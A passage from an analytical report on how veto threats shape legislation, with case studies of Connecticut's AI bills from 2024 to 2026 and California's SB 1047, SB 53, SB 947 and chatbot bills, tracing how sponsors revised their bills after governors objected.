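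Gilmour also looked at 86 prominent bills that became law in the same Congresses. Only one had passed while a veto threat still stood against it. This is consistent with the other studies, in which presidents signed many bills they had threatened to veto, because Congress and the president had time to settle their differences after the threat. A threat made while a bill is in committee may be a way to start negotiations, but the president is very likely to carry out a threat that still stands at the final vote.

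Congress can expect a veto without wanting one. Gilmour classes 28 of the 78 vetoes as likely attempts to embarrass the president, such as the estate tax repeal that Republicans passed in 2000, an election year. That is 36%, which is weaker support than one would expect for his conclusion that vetoes of important bills usually occur because the majority party "deliberately stages them." He classified the bills by himself, judging which issues would hurt the president. Cameron, using a different test, found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992.

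Some vetoes led to bargaining. In 1959 Congress passed a housing bill that President Dwight Eisenhower vetoed, then a smaller one that he also vetoed, and then a third that he signed.

Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, found a similar mixture in Bill Clinton's presidency. He traced the outcomes of 54 veto threats, mainly through newspaper reports:

- Congress gave in to 16 threats, either by dropping the bill or by removing what Clinton objected to.
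- It reached a compromise that Clinton signed in 12 cases.
- It refused to give way in 22 cases, and Clinton vetoed the bill.
- Clinton vetoed two bills despite a compromise, and backed down from two other threats.

Congress returned to the subject after 10 of the 24 vetoes. It compromised with Clinton in eight cases and gave in to him in two. It dropped the other 14 bills, which suggests that many of them had been more useful as campaign issues than as laws.

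Jarvis also argues that a president who never carries out a threat loses credibility. By some counts, George W. Bush made about 140 threats before his first veto in 2006, and some members of Congress had stopped taking them seriously by 2002. Counts depend heavily on which sources researchers use, and the Congressional Research Service found only 12 threats in formal statements from Bush's first six years.

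### Why governors do better on budgets

Research on governors has focused less on veto threats than on whether governors get what they ask for. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan 2018) compared governors' budget requests with the budgets legislatures enacted from 1987 to 2011. In states where a simple majority can override a veto, the legislators who passed the budget already have enough votes to override, so requiring three fifths or two thirds should give the governor more influence.

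The enacted budget was closer to the governor's request in those states by $20 to $33 per resident, a small part of budgets that ran to well over $1,000 per resident. For a state of Alabama's size, the difference comes to between $96 million and $158 million a year. The evidence is clearer for the two-thirds rule, which Connecticut, California, New York and Colorado use, than for the three-fifths rule, which few states have.

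States rarely change their override rules, so McGrath and colleagues mostly had to compare states with one another. Many of the states with a simple-majority rule are in or near the South, and some have a tradition of weak governors. The researchers adjusted for many differences, including each governor's success the year before, but acknowledge that such traditions could still affect the result.

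Negotiating an AI bill also differs from negotiating a budget. Kousser and Phillips (2012), in *The Power of American Governors*, point out that a state has to pass a budget. If the governor and legislature can't agree on one, both take the blame and the government may shut down, whereas existing law stays in force if they can't agree on a policy bill.

Kousser and Phillips tracked 1,088 proposals from governors' annual speeches in 28 states. Legislatures passed 41% of them and enacted a compromise on another 18%. Governors did better on budgets than on policy. When a governor proposed to raise or lower total spending or revenue, the final deal included about 70 cents of each dollar of proposed change.

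In 2006, New Hampshire Governor John Lynch wanted a government ethics law. Republican legislators passed a version that let lobbyists keep buying them unlimited meals, and Lynch threatened to veto it. He eventually signed a compromise that put only minor limits on the meals. The legislators were willing to go without a new law, and they knew that Lynch badly wanted one.

These results measure how well governors get their own proposals enacted, not how well they block other people's. When legislators want to regulate AI and the governor is content with existing law, the sponsors need a deal and the governor does not. The legislature could then have the weakness that Kousser and Phillips found in governors who want new policies. But a governor who wants to be known for signing an AI law is in a position closer to Lynch's.

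### Governors who face their own party

Presidents seldom threaten Congress when their own party controls it. The Congressional Research Service's counts, which again exclude spending bills, show how sharply the number changes:

| President and years | Control of Congress | Formal veto threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2001–2006 | Republicans held both chambers most of the time | 12 |
| Bush, 2007–2008 | Democrats held both chambers | 107 |
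| Obama, 2009–2010 | Democrats held both chambers | 8 |
| Obama, 2011–2014 | Republicans held the House, Democrats the Senate | 117 |
| Obama, 2015–2016 | Republicans held both chambers | 104 |

Spending bills are a partial exception. According to Hassell and Kernell's figures, Bush made veto threats against 66 riders between 2003 and 2006, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Clinton made none in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats controlled both.

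Only 12 of the 106 threats that Cameron and colleagues studied came under unified government, where one party holds the presidency and both chambers. Congress made some concessions in six of these cases, and the president signed five of the six bills. Congress made no concessions in the other six, and the president vetoed all of those bills. Under divided government, Congress made concessions on 67 of 94 threatened bills. Twelve cases are too few to show that threats work less well under unified government.

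Governors' vetoes follow the presidential pattern less closely. MultiState counted vetoes in the 2025–2026 sessions and found the highest rates in two Democratic trifectas, Colorado (7.98%) and California (3.31%). Wisconsin, where the parties share power, came third at 2.95%, and New York, another Democratic trifecta, came fourth at 1.22%. These rates appear to be shares of all bills introduced, for which the national average was 0.4%. Governors vetoed 4.4% of the bills that reached them.

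MultiState concludes that governors veto more bills in trifectas than in divided governments, but its list of the ten highest veto rates does not support that. Six of the ten states are trifectas and four have divided government, though divided governments make up less than 40% of all states. The counts are also preliminary because they date from June 2026, before California's legislature passed its end-of-session bills and New York's governor acted on most of that year's legislation.

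The high veto rates in Colorado and California show that governors can veto bills often even when their own party controls the legislature. But *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* (Klarner and Karch, 2008), a study of 48 states from 1971 to 2002, found that party control helped to explain how often governors used the veto, as did the governor's formal powers and the timing of elections. Differences between individual governors explained less.

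In the bargaining models, outcomes depend on how far apart the governor and legislature are on a bill, not on their parties. A moderate Democratic governor and a legislature that wants strict AI rules may be as far apart as a president and an opposing Congress. If so, the finding that threats usually bring some concession should apply to them too. McGrath and colleagues found that the override rule's estimated effect on budgets was almost the same whether or not one party controlled the state government. However, this is weak evidence because their published regressions have no term that would let the effect differ between the two cases.

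Hassell and Kernell's results may apply less well to governors' threats. They think presidents' threats work largely because the president's party uses the Senate's rules to delay a bill. The filibuster is not a strong constraint in state legislatures, and in a trifecta the governor's party already holds the majority. A governor's threat is more likely to work by persuading a speaker not to call a vote, as in Connecticut.

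Public threats may also be a poorer guide to what happens within a party than between parties. Cameron and colleagues examined 30 vetoes under unified government and found no threat on the public record for 23 of them. Under divided government, 70 of 132 vetoes came without a public threat. Some of those presidents may have given no warning, but others probably warned allies in Congress privately. A governor's staff can also privately warn a sponsor from their own party, and a researcher who searches newspapers for threats would miss it.

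## Bills stopped before the final vote: Connecticut, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the speaker of the Connecticut House, Matt Ritter, never called a vote on Senator James Maroney's AI bills, so Governor Ned Lamont didn't have to veto them. Lamont signed a third version in 2026, after Maroney had narrowed its rules for businesses and added parts of two bills that the governor wanted.

### Why a speaker withholds a vote

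A bill that has passed the Connecticut Senate goes onto the House calendar, a list of bills ready for debate. The House votes on it only if the speaker calls it. If the House has not passed it by the end of the session, the bill fails.

A speaker who expects a veto has good reason not to call the bill for a vote. The vote would put members on record about a divisive subject without producing a law. Debate would also take time at the end of the session, when many other bills are waiting. The House spent three hours on Maroney's 2026 bill, even though few members opposed it.

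Governor Lamont benefits too, because he doesn't have to veto one of his own party's priority bills. He may not even have to threaten a veto, which he generally dislikes doing, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*.

When a bill stops before the final vote, its supporters lose the chance to override a veto. Maroney's bill passed the Senate in 2024 with 24 of 36 votes, exactly two thirds, and in 2025 with 32. Nobody knows whether the House would also have reached two thirds. The supporters also never received a veto message, so they had to rely on testimony, interviews and private talks to work out what Lamont would sign.

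Outsiders can't easily tell whether a speaker is protecting the governor or has objections of his own, but Ritter's comments suggest that Lamont was the main obstacle. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said of Maroney in 2024. A year later, he said the House would "love to run the bill" if Maroney could reach a deal with the administration (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). The House passed the 2026 bill easily once Lamont supported it, but the bill had changed so much by then that some members may have voted for it for reasons other than his support.

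### 2024: The speaker asks for a clear threat

Maroney's first AI law, in 2023, required the state government to disclose its own use of AI. His 2024 bill, Senate Bill 2, would have applied to businesses. From July 2025, it would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, which are, broadly, those that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan.

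Companies would also have needed a risk management policy before releasing such a system, according to *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024). Other rules covered general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

The committee's version of *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024) defined algorithmic discrimination to include "unjustified differential treatment or impact." A court could have read those words to cover treatment that no existing law forbids. Maroney's 2025 bill covered only unlawful treatment.

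The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 members, opposed the 2024 bill, but Microsoft and IBM supported it, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposition to neutrality. Lamont was therefore more cautious about the bill than some of the industry's largest companies.

Ritter warned Maroney in April that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill, but the governor's office still worried that it would "stymie innovation." The Senate passed it anyway on April 24, with Democrats in favor and Republicans opposed.

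After the Senate vote, Ritter suggested he might call the bill for a vote unless the administration stated its position outright. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said. An explicit threat would show the bill's supporters that Lamont was responsible for stopping it. Lamont then said he would veto the bill, and the session ended on May 8 without a House vote.

Lamont told the news site CT Insider that he didn't want 50 states each writing their own AI rules and was "not convinced" that Connecticut should go first. He suggested that governors work together. He feared that burdensome rules would send AI startups to Georgia or Texas, and he thought the bill, which legislators had spent two weeks rewriting, was moving too fast. He supported a narrower bill instead, against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. That bill covered deepfake pornography and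 deceptive media shortly before elections.

Lamont's worry about going first became less relevant when Colorado enacted a similar law that year. In 2025 he objected that Connecticut's rules would still be "stricter and broader than most."

Newsday (2024) reported that Maroney was disappointed but expected something to pass the next year. Ritter pointed to a paid sick leave bill that narrowly failed in 2023 and passed in 2024, partly because legislators knew what could pass. A sponsor whose bill dies in the House can learn something similar, but only if the governor makes clear what he would accept.

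### 2025: A deal with Republicans

Maroney's next bill, also called Senate Bill 2, again required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the bill, before the Senate changed it, would have required companies that use high-risk systems to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact before using it, and check it every year for discrimination. It would also have required a developer to notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 people.

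The bill also gave companies some protection. Courts would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it followed the rules. Only the attorney general could enforce them, and companies would have a one-year grace period to correct violations.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes a February hearing at which Lamont's administration explained its objections. Daniel O'Keefe, the state's economic development commissioner, opposed the bill's first ten sections, which contained the regulations. He argued that existing law made the rules on discrimination unnecessary and that companies might leave the state rather than comply. If Congress didn't act, he wanted Connecticut to work with neighboring states. He supported the aims of the remaining sections, which promoted the AI industry, but wanted their wording to follow Lamont's competing bill more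 closely.

Other state agencies disagreed with O'Keefe. The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities strongly supported Maroney's bill. It argued that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination, so companies need to watch for unintended bias.

Maroney drafted a compromise that would have replaced the new duties with an incentive. The amendment, also titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), would have barred courts from awarding punitive damages against a company for algorithmic discrimination if it had used a high-risk system responsibly. A company could qualify by following a recognized standard, such as the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, or by running its own risk program and assessing the system's impact. A company that acted willfully or with gross negligence would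 lose the protection.

Companies could have ignored these standards without breaking any new rule, although they could still have faced punitive damages. The Senate didn't adopt this version, so the bill lost even its voluntary approach to discrimination.

Senate Democrats instead spent May 14 negotiating with Republicans. The resulting amendment removed the duty of reasonable care, all duties on developers, and the rules for general-purpose models and synthetic content. CT Mirror (2025) reported that four Republican senators co-sponsored it. One of them, John Kissel, had warned in 2024 that the earlier bill would make Connecticut a "nanny state." All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for the revised bill.

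The deal won votes the bill did not need to pass the Senate, but it did not win Lamont's support. It even weakened the regulatory sandbox he wanted. The earlier text required the state to set up and run one, while the amended text required only a plan, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. The amendment also removed nearly all exemptions from the remaining disclosure rule. CBIA, the state's main business association, noted in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that this extended the rule to more businesses.

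Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for the revised bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it." It lacked the protection against algorithmic discrimination that had been important to him and other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus. In his view, legislators were again treating harm to vulnerable people as "the cost of business."

The details of the bill support Winfield's objection. The bill still required companies to tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision, and to give reasons if the decision went against them. But people could appeal only if the decision relied on incorrect personal data. Maroney had told reporters that some algorithms disadvantage people whose names sound Black. An applicant's name is accurate data, so a person who was denied a job or a loan for that reason would have had no right to appeal.

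Lamont answered that the state's consumer protection laws were already "really strong." Discrimination would have remained illegal without the new duties, and the disclosures might have helped some people discover it. But a company can use an impact assessment to look for a pattern across thousands of decisions, which an applicant who sees only one decision cannot do. So the dispute was mostly about who should look for discrimination, and whether a company should have to do so before anyone complains.

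The bill reached the House calendar on May 16, and the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history lists no later action. Lamont's own AI bill didn't pass either. It left committee on the same day as Maroney's, and *An Act Addressing Innovations In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page from the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, lists nothing after April 3.

Several parts of Senate Bill 2 became law anyway. The budget bill made it a crime to share deepfake pornography without the consent of the person shown, and provided $500,000 for an online AI academy. Lamont had supported the deepfake ban and more spending on AI training. CT Mirror (2025) reported that a separate privacy law let consumers opt out of some automated decisions and question the results. So the legislature was willing to pass AI measures if they didn't come with the rules Lamont opposed.

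Maroney partly blamed himself, regretting that he had not done the work "to build a bigger coalition," according to MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025).

### 2026: The governor's bills join Maroney's

In the first days of the 2026 session, Maroney held a joint press conference with a more powerful ally, Attorney General William Tong, who backed many of the ideas in Maroney's new bill, Senate Bill 5. Lamont's own AI proposals that year included Senate Bill 86, which contained a regulatory sandbox, and House Bill 5037, which covered children's use of social media and AI chatbots.

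On April 21 Maroney replaced the text of Senate Bill 5 with a version that included parts of both, along with rules on automated employment decisions from another committee's bill. The Senate passed it that evening by 32 votes to 4, the same margin as in 2025. The House passed it on May 1 by 131 to 17.

Combining the bills gave Lamont a reason to want Maroney's bill to pass, since a veto would now also reject his own proposals. CT Mirror (2026) took the merger as a sign that the governor was willing to tie his bills to Maroney's. Lamont and Maroney had reached a deal, the condition Ritter had set in 2025, and the House majority leader now called the bill a priority.

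The merger also brought new opponents. Parents, technology policy groups and digital rights organizations had criticized House Bill 5037 for interfering in family decisions and warned that companies would have to collect more personal data to verify users' ages. Republican senators complained that the 40-section bill had changed so late. "I just got this bill," said Senator Rob Sampson, who counted three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours, according to CT Mirror.

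Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026). Marmor and fellow lawyers give May 29. The public signing ceremony, which Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) announced for June 2, may explain some of the confusion.

### What the three bills required

The 2025 column shows the bill that the Senate passed, after the deal with Republicans.

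| Provision | Senate Bill 2, 2024 | Senate Bill 2, 2025 | Senate Bill 5, 2026 (now law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Removed before the vote | Not required, but existing bans on employment discrimination cover automated decisions |
| Risk management for high-risk systems | Required | Removed before the vote | Not required |
| Automated decisions covered | Hiring, student admissions and lending, among others | Employment, education, lending, housing, and legal and government services | Employment |
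| Main duty to people affected by decisions | Protect them from discrimination | Give notice and reasons, and let them correct data and appeal | Give notice (sources disagree about reasons) |
| General-purpose and frontier models | Documentation and other rules | Removed before the vote | Protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers |
| Synthetic images and other content | Crime to share certain images | Crime to share intimate images | Developers must make synthetic content detectable |
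| Support for industry and workers | Worker training, a computing cluster and an advisory council | An AI academy, and plans for a safety institute and a sandbox | Wider use of the AI academy, and a plan for a sandbox |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general only | Attorney general for employment rules; users and parents can sue over AI companions |
| Start of main duties | July 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 to January 2028 |

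Employers must tell workers and applicants when an automated system plays a substantial part in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. Marmor and colleagues write that the law also requires employers to explain a decision that goes against someone, but the legislature's brief summary, by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), mentions only disclosures and a written notice.

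The law's strictest new rules concern AI companions, chatbots designed to keep up a relationship with a user. Operators must try to detect signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm and follow a set procedure in response. They may not offer minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage harmful behavior or engage in romantic or sexual interactions. Social media companies must verify users' ages and get a parent's permission before showing minors addictive algorithmic feeds, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The 2025 bill had no rules on either subject.

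The law bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, such as a model that materially contributes to the deaths of 50 or more people. Marmor and colleagues add that developers must set up anonymous reporting channels, investigate reports and update their directors every quarter. These rules help employees report dangers, but the law doesn't require the kind of safety plan that some other states do.

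The law also revives the idea behind Maroney's rejected 2025 compromise. Companies that use AI can apply to join a voluntary program run by the state's consumer protection department. Approved companies are legally presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy law, according to Marmor and colleagues.

### Why Lamont signed the third bill

With the 2026 law, Lamont got much of what he had held out for. The law regulates fewer automated decisions than either earlier bill and leaves out the duty that Winfield wanted. It deals with discrimination as Lamont's administration had proposed in 2025, by confirming that existing law covers AI.

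But Maroney's final bill was stronger than the 2025 version in some ways. The law protects whistleblowers and lets families sue over AI companions, which the 2025 bill did not do. It also requires developers to make synthetic content detectable, a duty that senators had removed in 2025. Lamont was evidently willing to accept some new duties for AI companies, particularly to protect children. When he signed the law, he praised it for "protecting children, ensuring workers are being treated fairly, and promoting innovation."

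Connecticut was also less likely to be an outlier by 2026. Lamont had said in 2024 that the state shouldn't act alone, and this bill mostly followed other states. Marmor and colleagues name eight other states that regulate AI companions and three with sandbox laws. California already protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, and both California and Colorado had rules on automated employment decisions.

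Attorney General Tong's support probably helped, but its effect is hard to isolate. Tong endorsed the bill early in the session, and Lamont's office later described the law as the joint work of Tong, Maroney and the governor. Lamont's own proposals went into the bill in the same session, so it might have passed without Tong's support.

The bargaining models offer another explanation. A governor who expects a sponsor to return with a better offer can gain by refusing the first one. Lamont's two refusals fit that pattern, but they would also fit a governor who wanted no law in 2024 and changed his mind as concern about children and chatbots grew. His public statements don't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

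Either way, the refusals delayed protection for workers and job applicants. The 2024 bill's duty to prevent discrimination would have taken effect in July 2025. The 2026 law's narrower employment rules cover only systems that employers start using in October 2027 or later.

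## Bills rewritten after a veto: California, 2024 to 2026

Maroney's first two bills died in the Connecticut House before Lamont could veto them. California's legislature passed its disputed AI bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one on catastrophic risks in 2024 and others on automated firing and children's chatbots in 2025. Within a year of each veto, he signed a new bill on the same subject. Unlike Maroney, the sponsors of the new bills had a signed message from the governor setting out his objections. The new laws met some of those objections but left others unanswered, including the one Newsom had put first.

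### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to stop the most powerful AI models from causing disasters, such as mass deaths or cyberattacks that cost more than $500 million. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

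According to an early California State Assembly committee analysis, developers would also have had to undergo outside audits. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

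### Concessions in August 2024

Wiener announced a long list of amendments on August 15, about two weeks before the final votes. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Several amendments weakened the bill. The attorney general could now seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, so skipping safety tests would not by itself have led to a fine. Developers no longer had to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency. People who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a particular purpose) had no duties under the bill.

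The amended bill also changed developers' central duty from providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster to taking "reasonable care," the usual standard in American negligence cases. A developer can meet that standard even if something later goes wrong.

Other amendments strengthened the bill. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to a regulator. Auditors would have had to follow binding rules and pay fines for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

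Calvin attributes the changes to conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers, who release models that anyone can download and modify. Wiener said he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Neither man presented the amendments as a response to a veto threat. But companies that dislike a bill also lobby the governor, so Wiener may have hoped that satisfying them would make a veto less likely.

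Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the Senate then approved it 29 to 9. An override takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill had enough support in the Senate but was five votes short in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden a veto for more than 40 years.

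### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. He gave several reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024):

- **Size.** A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.
- **Use.** The bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.
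- **Innovation.** The rules might hold back work that benefits the public.
- **Evidence.** A law should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis," meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing, and should keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said he would support safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors." Unlike Lamont, he was willing to have his state act alone if Congress did nothing.

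Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to drafting the next bill because his objections suggested conflicting changes. His concern that small models could be as dangerous as large ones suggested covering more developers, while his concern for innovation suggested giving developers fewer duties. He named no threshold he would accept, and he did not specifically criticize the audits, the off switch or the liability for harm.

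Newsom's reasons also didn't concern the provisions that Wiener had softened in August. If anything, the exemption for cheaper fine-tuning had moved the bill away from Newsom's position, since it freed smaller developers from any duty. As in Matthews's model, the veto doesn't show that Wiener had come close to a bill Newsom would accept.

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

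### The governor's experts

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he redirected the issue to a working group he had chosen, announcing that its experts would help the state develop rules for frontier AI. The group's leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

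The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modeling and simulations, the kind of evidence that Newsom had found lacking. It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, and it supports independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It advises against using computing power as the only test of which models to regulate. It does not endorse or oppose any bill.

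Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology noted. The authors argued that California could be a model for policy elsewhere.

In a June 2025 press release, Newsom thanked the group for its "important report" (Governor of California, 2025). His praise gave Wiener a safer starting point than the veto message had, because a bill that followed the report would follow advice the governor had requested and publicly welcomed.

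### How SB 53 answered the veto

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added rules on transparency and incident reporting in July 2025, after the report came out. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. New York later borrowed much of the bill's text.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | What Newsom or the working group had said | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
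|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train very large, expensive models | Newsom: size is a poor guide to danger. Working group: computing power should not be the only test | Those that train very large models, with most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required and published | Newsom: developers must adopt safety protocols. Working group: they should publish more | Required and published |
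| Liability for disasters | Duty of reasonable care | Newsom: bad actors should face severe consequences | No duty of care, but fines for breaking the law's own rules |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Newsom: no specific objection | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Newsom: no specific objection. Working group: favored independent evaluation | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Working group: favored a reporting system | Usually within 15 days |
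| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Working group: favored protection | Employees who work on safety risks |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could involve at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The news site calls the law a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state regulatory control. Developers must also tell the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Legislature exempted those assessments from public records requests.

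SB 53 followed the working group's report more closely than the veto message. Newsom's first objection was that the vetoed bill singled out the largest models, and SB 53 does too. It also applies whether or not a company uses a model for high-risk purposes. It drops the duty of care, the off switch and the audits, none of which Newsom had criticized by name. If Wiener had taken the veto message literally, he would have written a law that covered small models or regulated particular uses of AI, and he might have gained new opponents without winning over the governor.

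The objection about size may never have been decisive. A governor may find it easier to say that a bill misses the real dangers than that it burdens one of the state's most important industries. But the objection may also have mattered less for a milder law. A company that only has to publish a plan and report incidents is little affected by a badly drawn threshold, and a transparency law is less likely to give the public a false sense of security.

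SB 53 partly met Newsom's demand for a law that could keep pace with the technology. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### The late cuts to SB 53

Amendments shortly before the final votes in September 2025 weakened SB 53. They removed a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors, cut the maximum fine to $1 million per violation, and narrowed both the incidents that developers must report and the group of workers who have whistleblower protection. In the final text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

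Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, linked the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry. It is unclear who asked for each change. Companies may have persuaded Wiener or legislators whose votes he needed. Newsom's staff may have asked for some of the cuts in private. Wiener may also have made them without being asked, to avoid losing a second bill to a veto.

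The veto therefore can't explain all the cuts. The removal of the audits is the hardest to attribute to it, because the governor's own working group had favored independent evaluation and his veto message had not objected to audits. Still, a governor's staff can privately oppose a provision that the governor has never criticized in public.

### Automated firing: SB 7 and SB 947

Newsom vetoed several more AI bills on October 13, 2025, including SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act." The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. It would also have barred employers from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer workers' religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Employers would have had to notify workers before using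 an automated system for employment decisions, and workers could have requested the data behind some of those decisions.

This veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), was much more specific than the one on SB 1047. Newsom objected that the notice rule would apply to any business using "even the most innocuous tools." He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main source of data, since employers can use ratings to reward good work, and wanted legislators to address specific abuses instead. He wrote that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would partly cover automated discipline and firing, and that the state should see how well those rules worked before passing a new law.

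The governor did not criticize the requirement for human involvement in firing decisions, except to suggest that it might be premature. That requirement became the core of SB 947, which he signed on September 30, 2026. The summaries of the bill in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) and Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) include no general notice rule or limit on customer ratings, so the bill appears to have met his objections to both.

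SB 947 did not address Newsom's objection about timing. Businesses were not due to comply with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions until January 2027, so nobody could yet judge how well the rules worked. Newsom signed the bill anyway. Either he had come to see the problem as more urgent, or timing had mattered less to him than his other two objections.

Political pressure had also grown. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory when Newsom signed several workplace AI bills that it had sponsored, and Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, judged that unions had done well overall. Other new laws require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff and ban surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. According to Merchant, another bars employers from using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions. Each law targets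 a specific practice, as Newsom had recommended when he vetoed SB 7. Workers may have gained more from these separate bills than they lost when the main bill became narrower.

In two other veto messages from the same day, Newsom raised objections that differed in how easily a sponsor could meet them. SB 11 would have updated the law on impersonation to cover digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Newsom objected only to a clause that required companies to link to a warning for users. A sponsor could meet that objection by deleting the clause, and in 2026 Newsom signed a law that updated the state's rules on likeness and impersonation. He called SB 771, on social media algorithms and civil rights, "premature" because he first wanted to know whether existing law was enough. A sponsor cannot meet that objection by redrafting the bill and has to wait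 or produce evidence that existing law has failed.

### Children's chatbots: AB 1064 and SB 1119

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. That behavior included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit conversations, and putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or safety. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, Newsday reported.

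Before the bill reached Newsom, Senate amendments removed several kinds of AI product that had drawn opposition and left only companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). The definition still covered general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT if they simulated a lasting relationship.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and judge its output. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had made much the same case. It argued that no company could guarantee that a general-purpose model would never encourage disordered eating, because advice on healthy food could have that effect on a user who had not disclosed an illness. The coalition also cited the example of a seven-year-old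 asking about Santa Claus.

The objection has some force, because a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject is foreseeably capable of handling some of them badly, even if its developer takes great care. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. The dispute was over whether a company could ever show that a chatbot was safe enough, which depended on how strictly a court would read the words "foreseeably capable."

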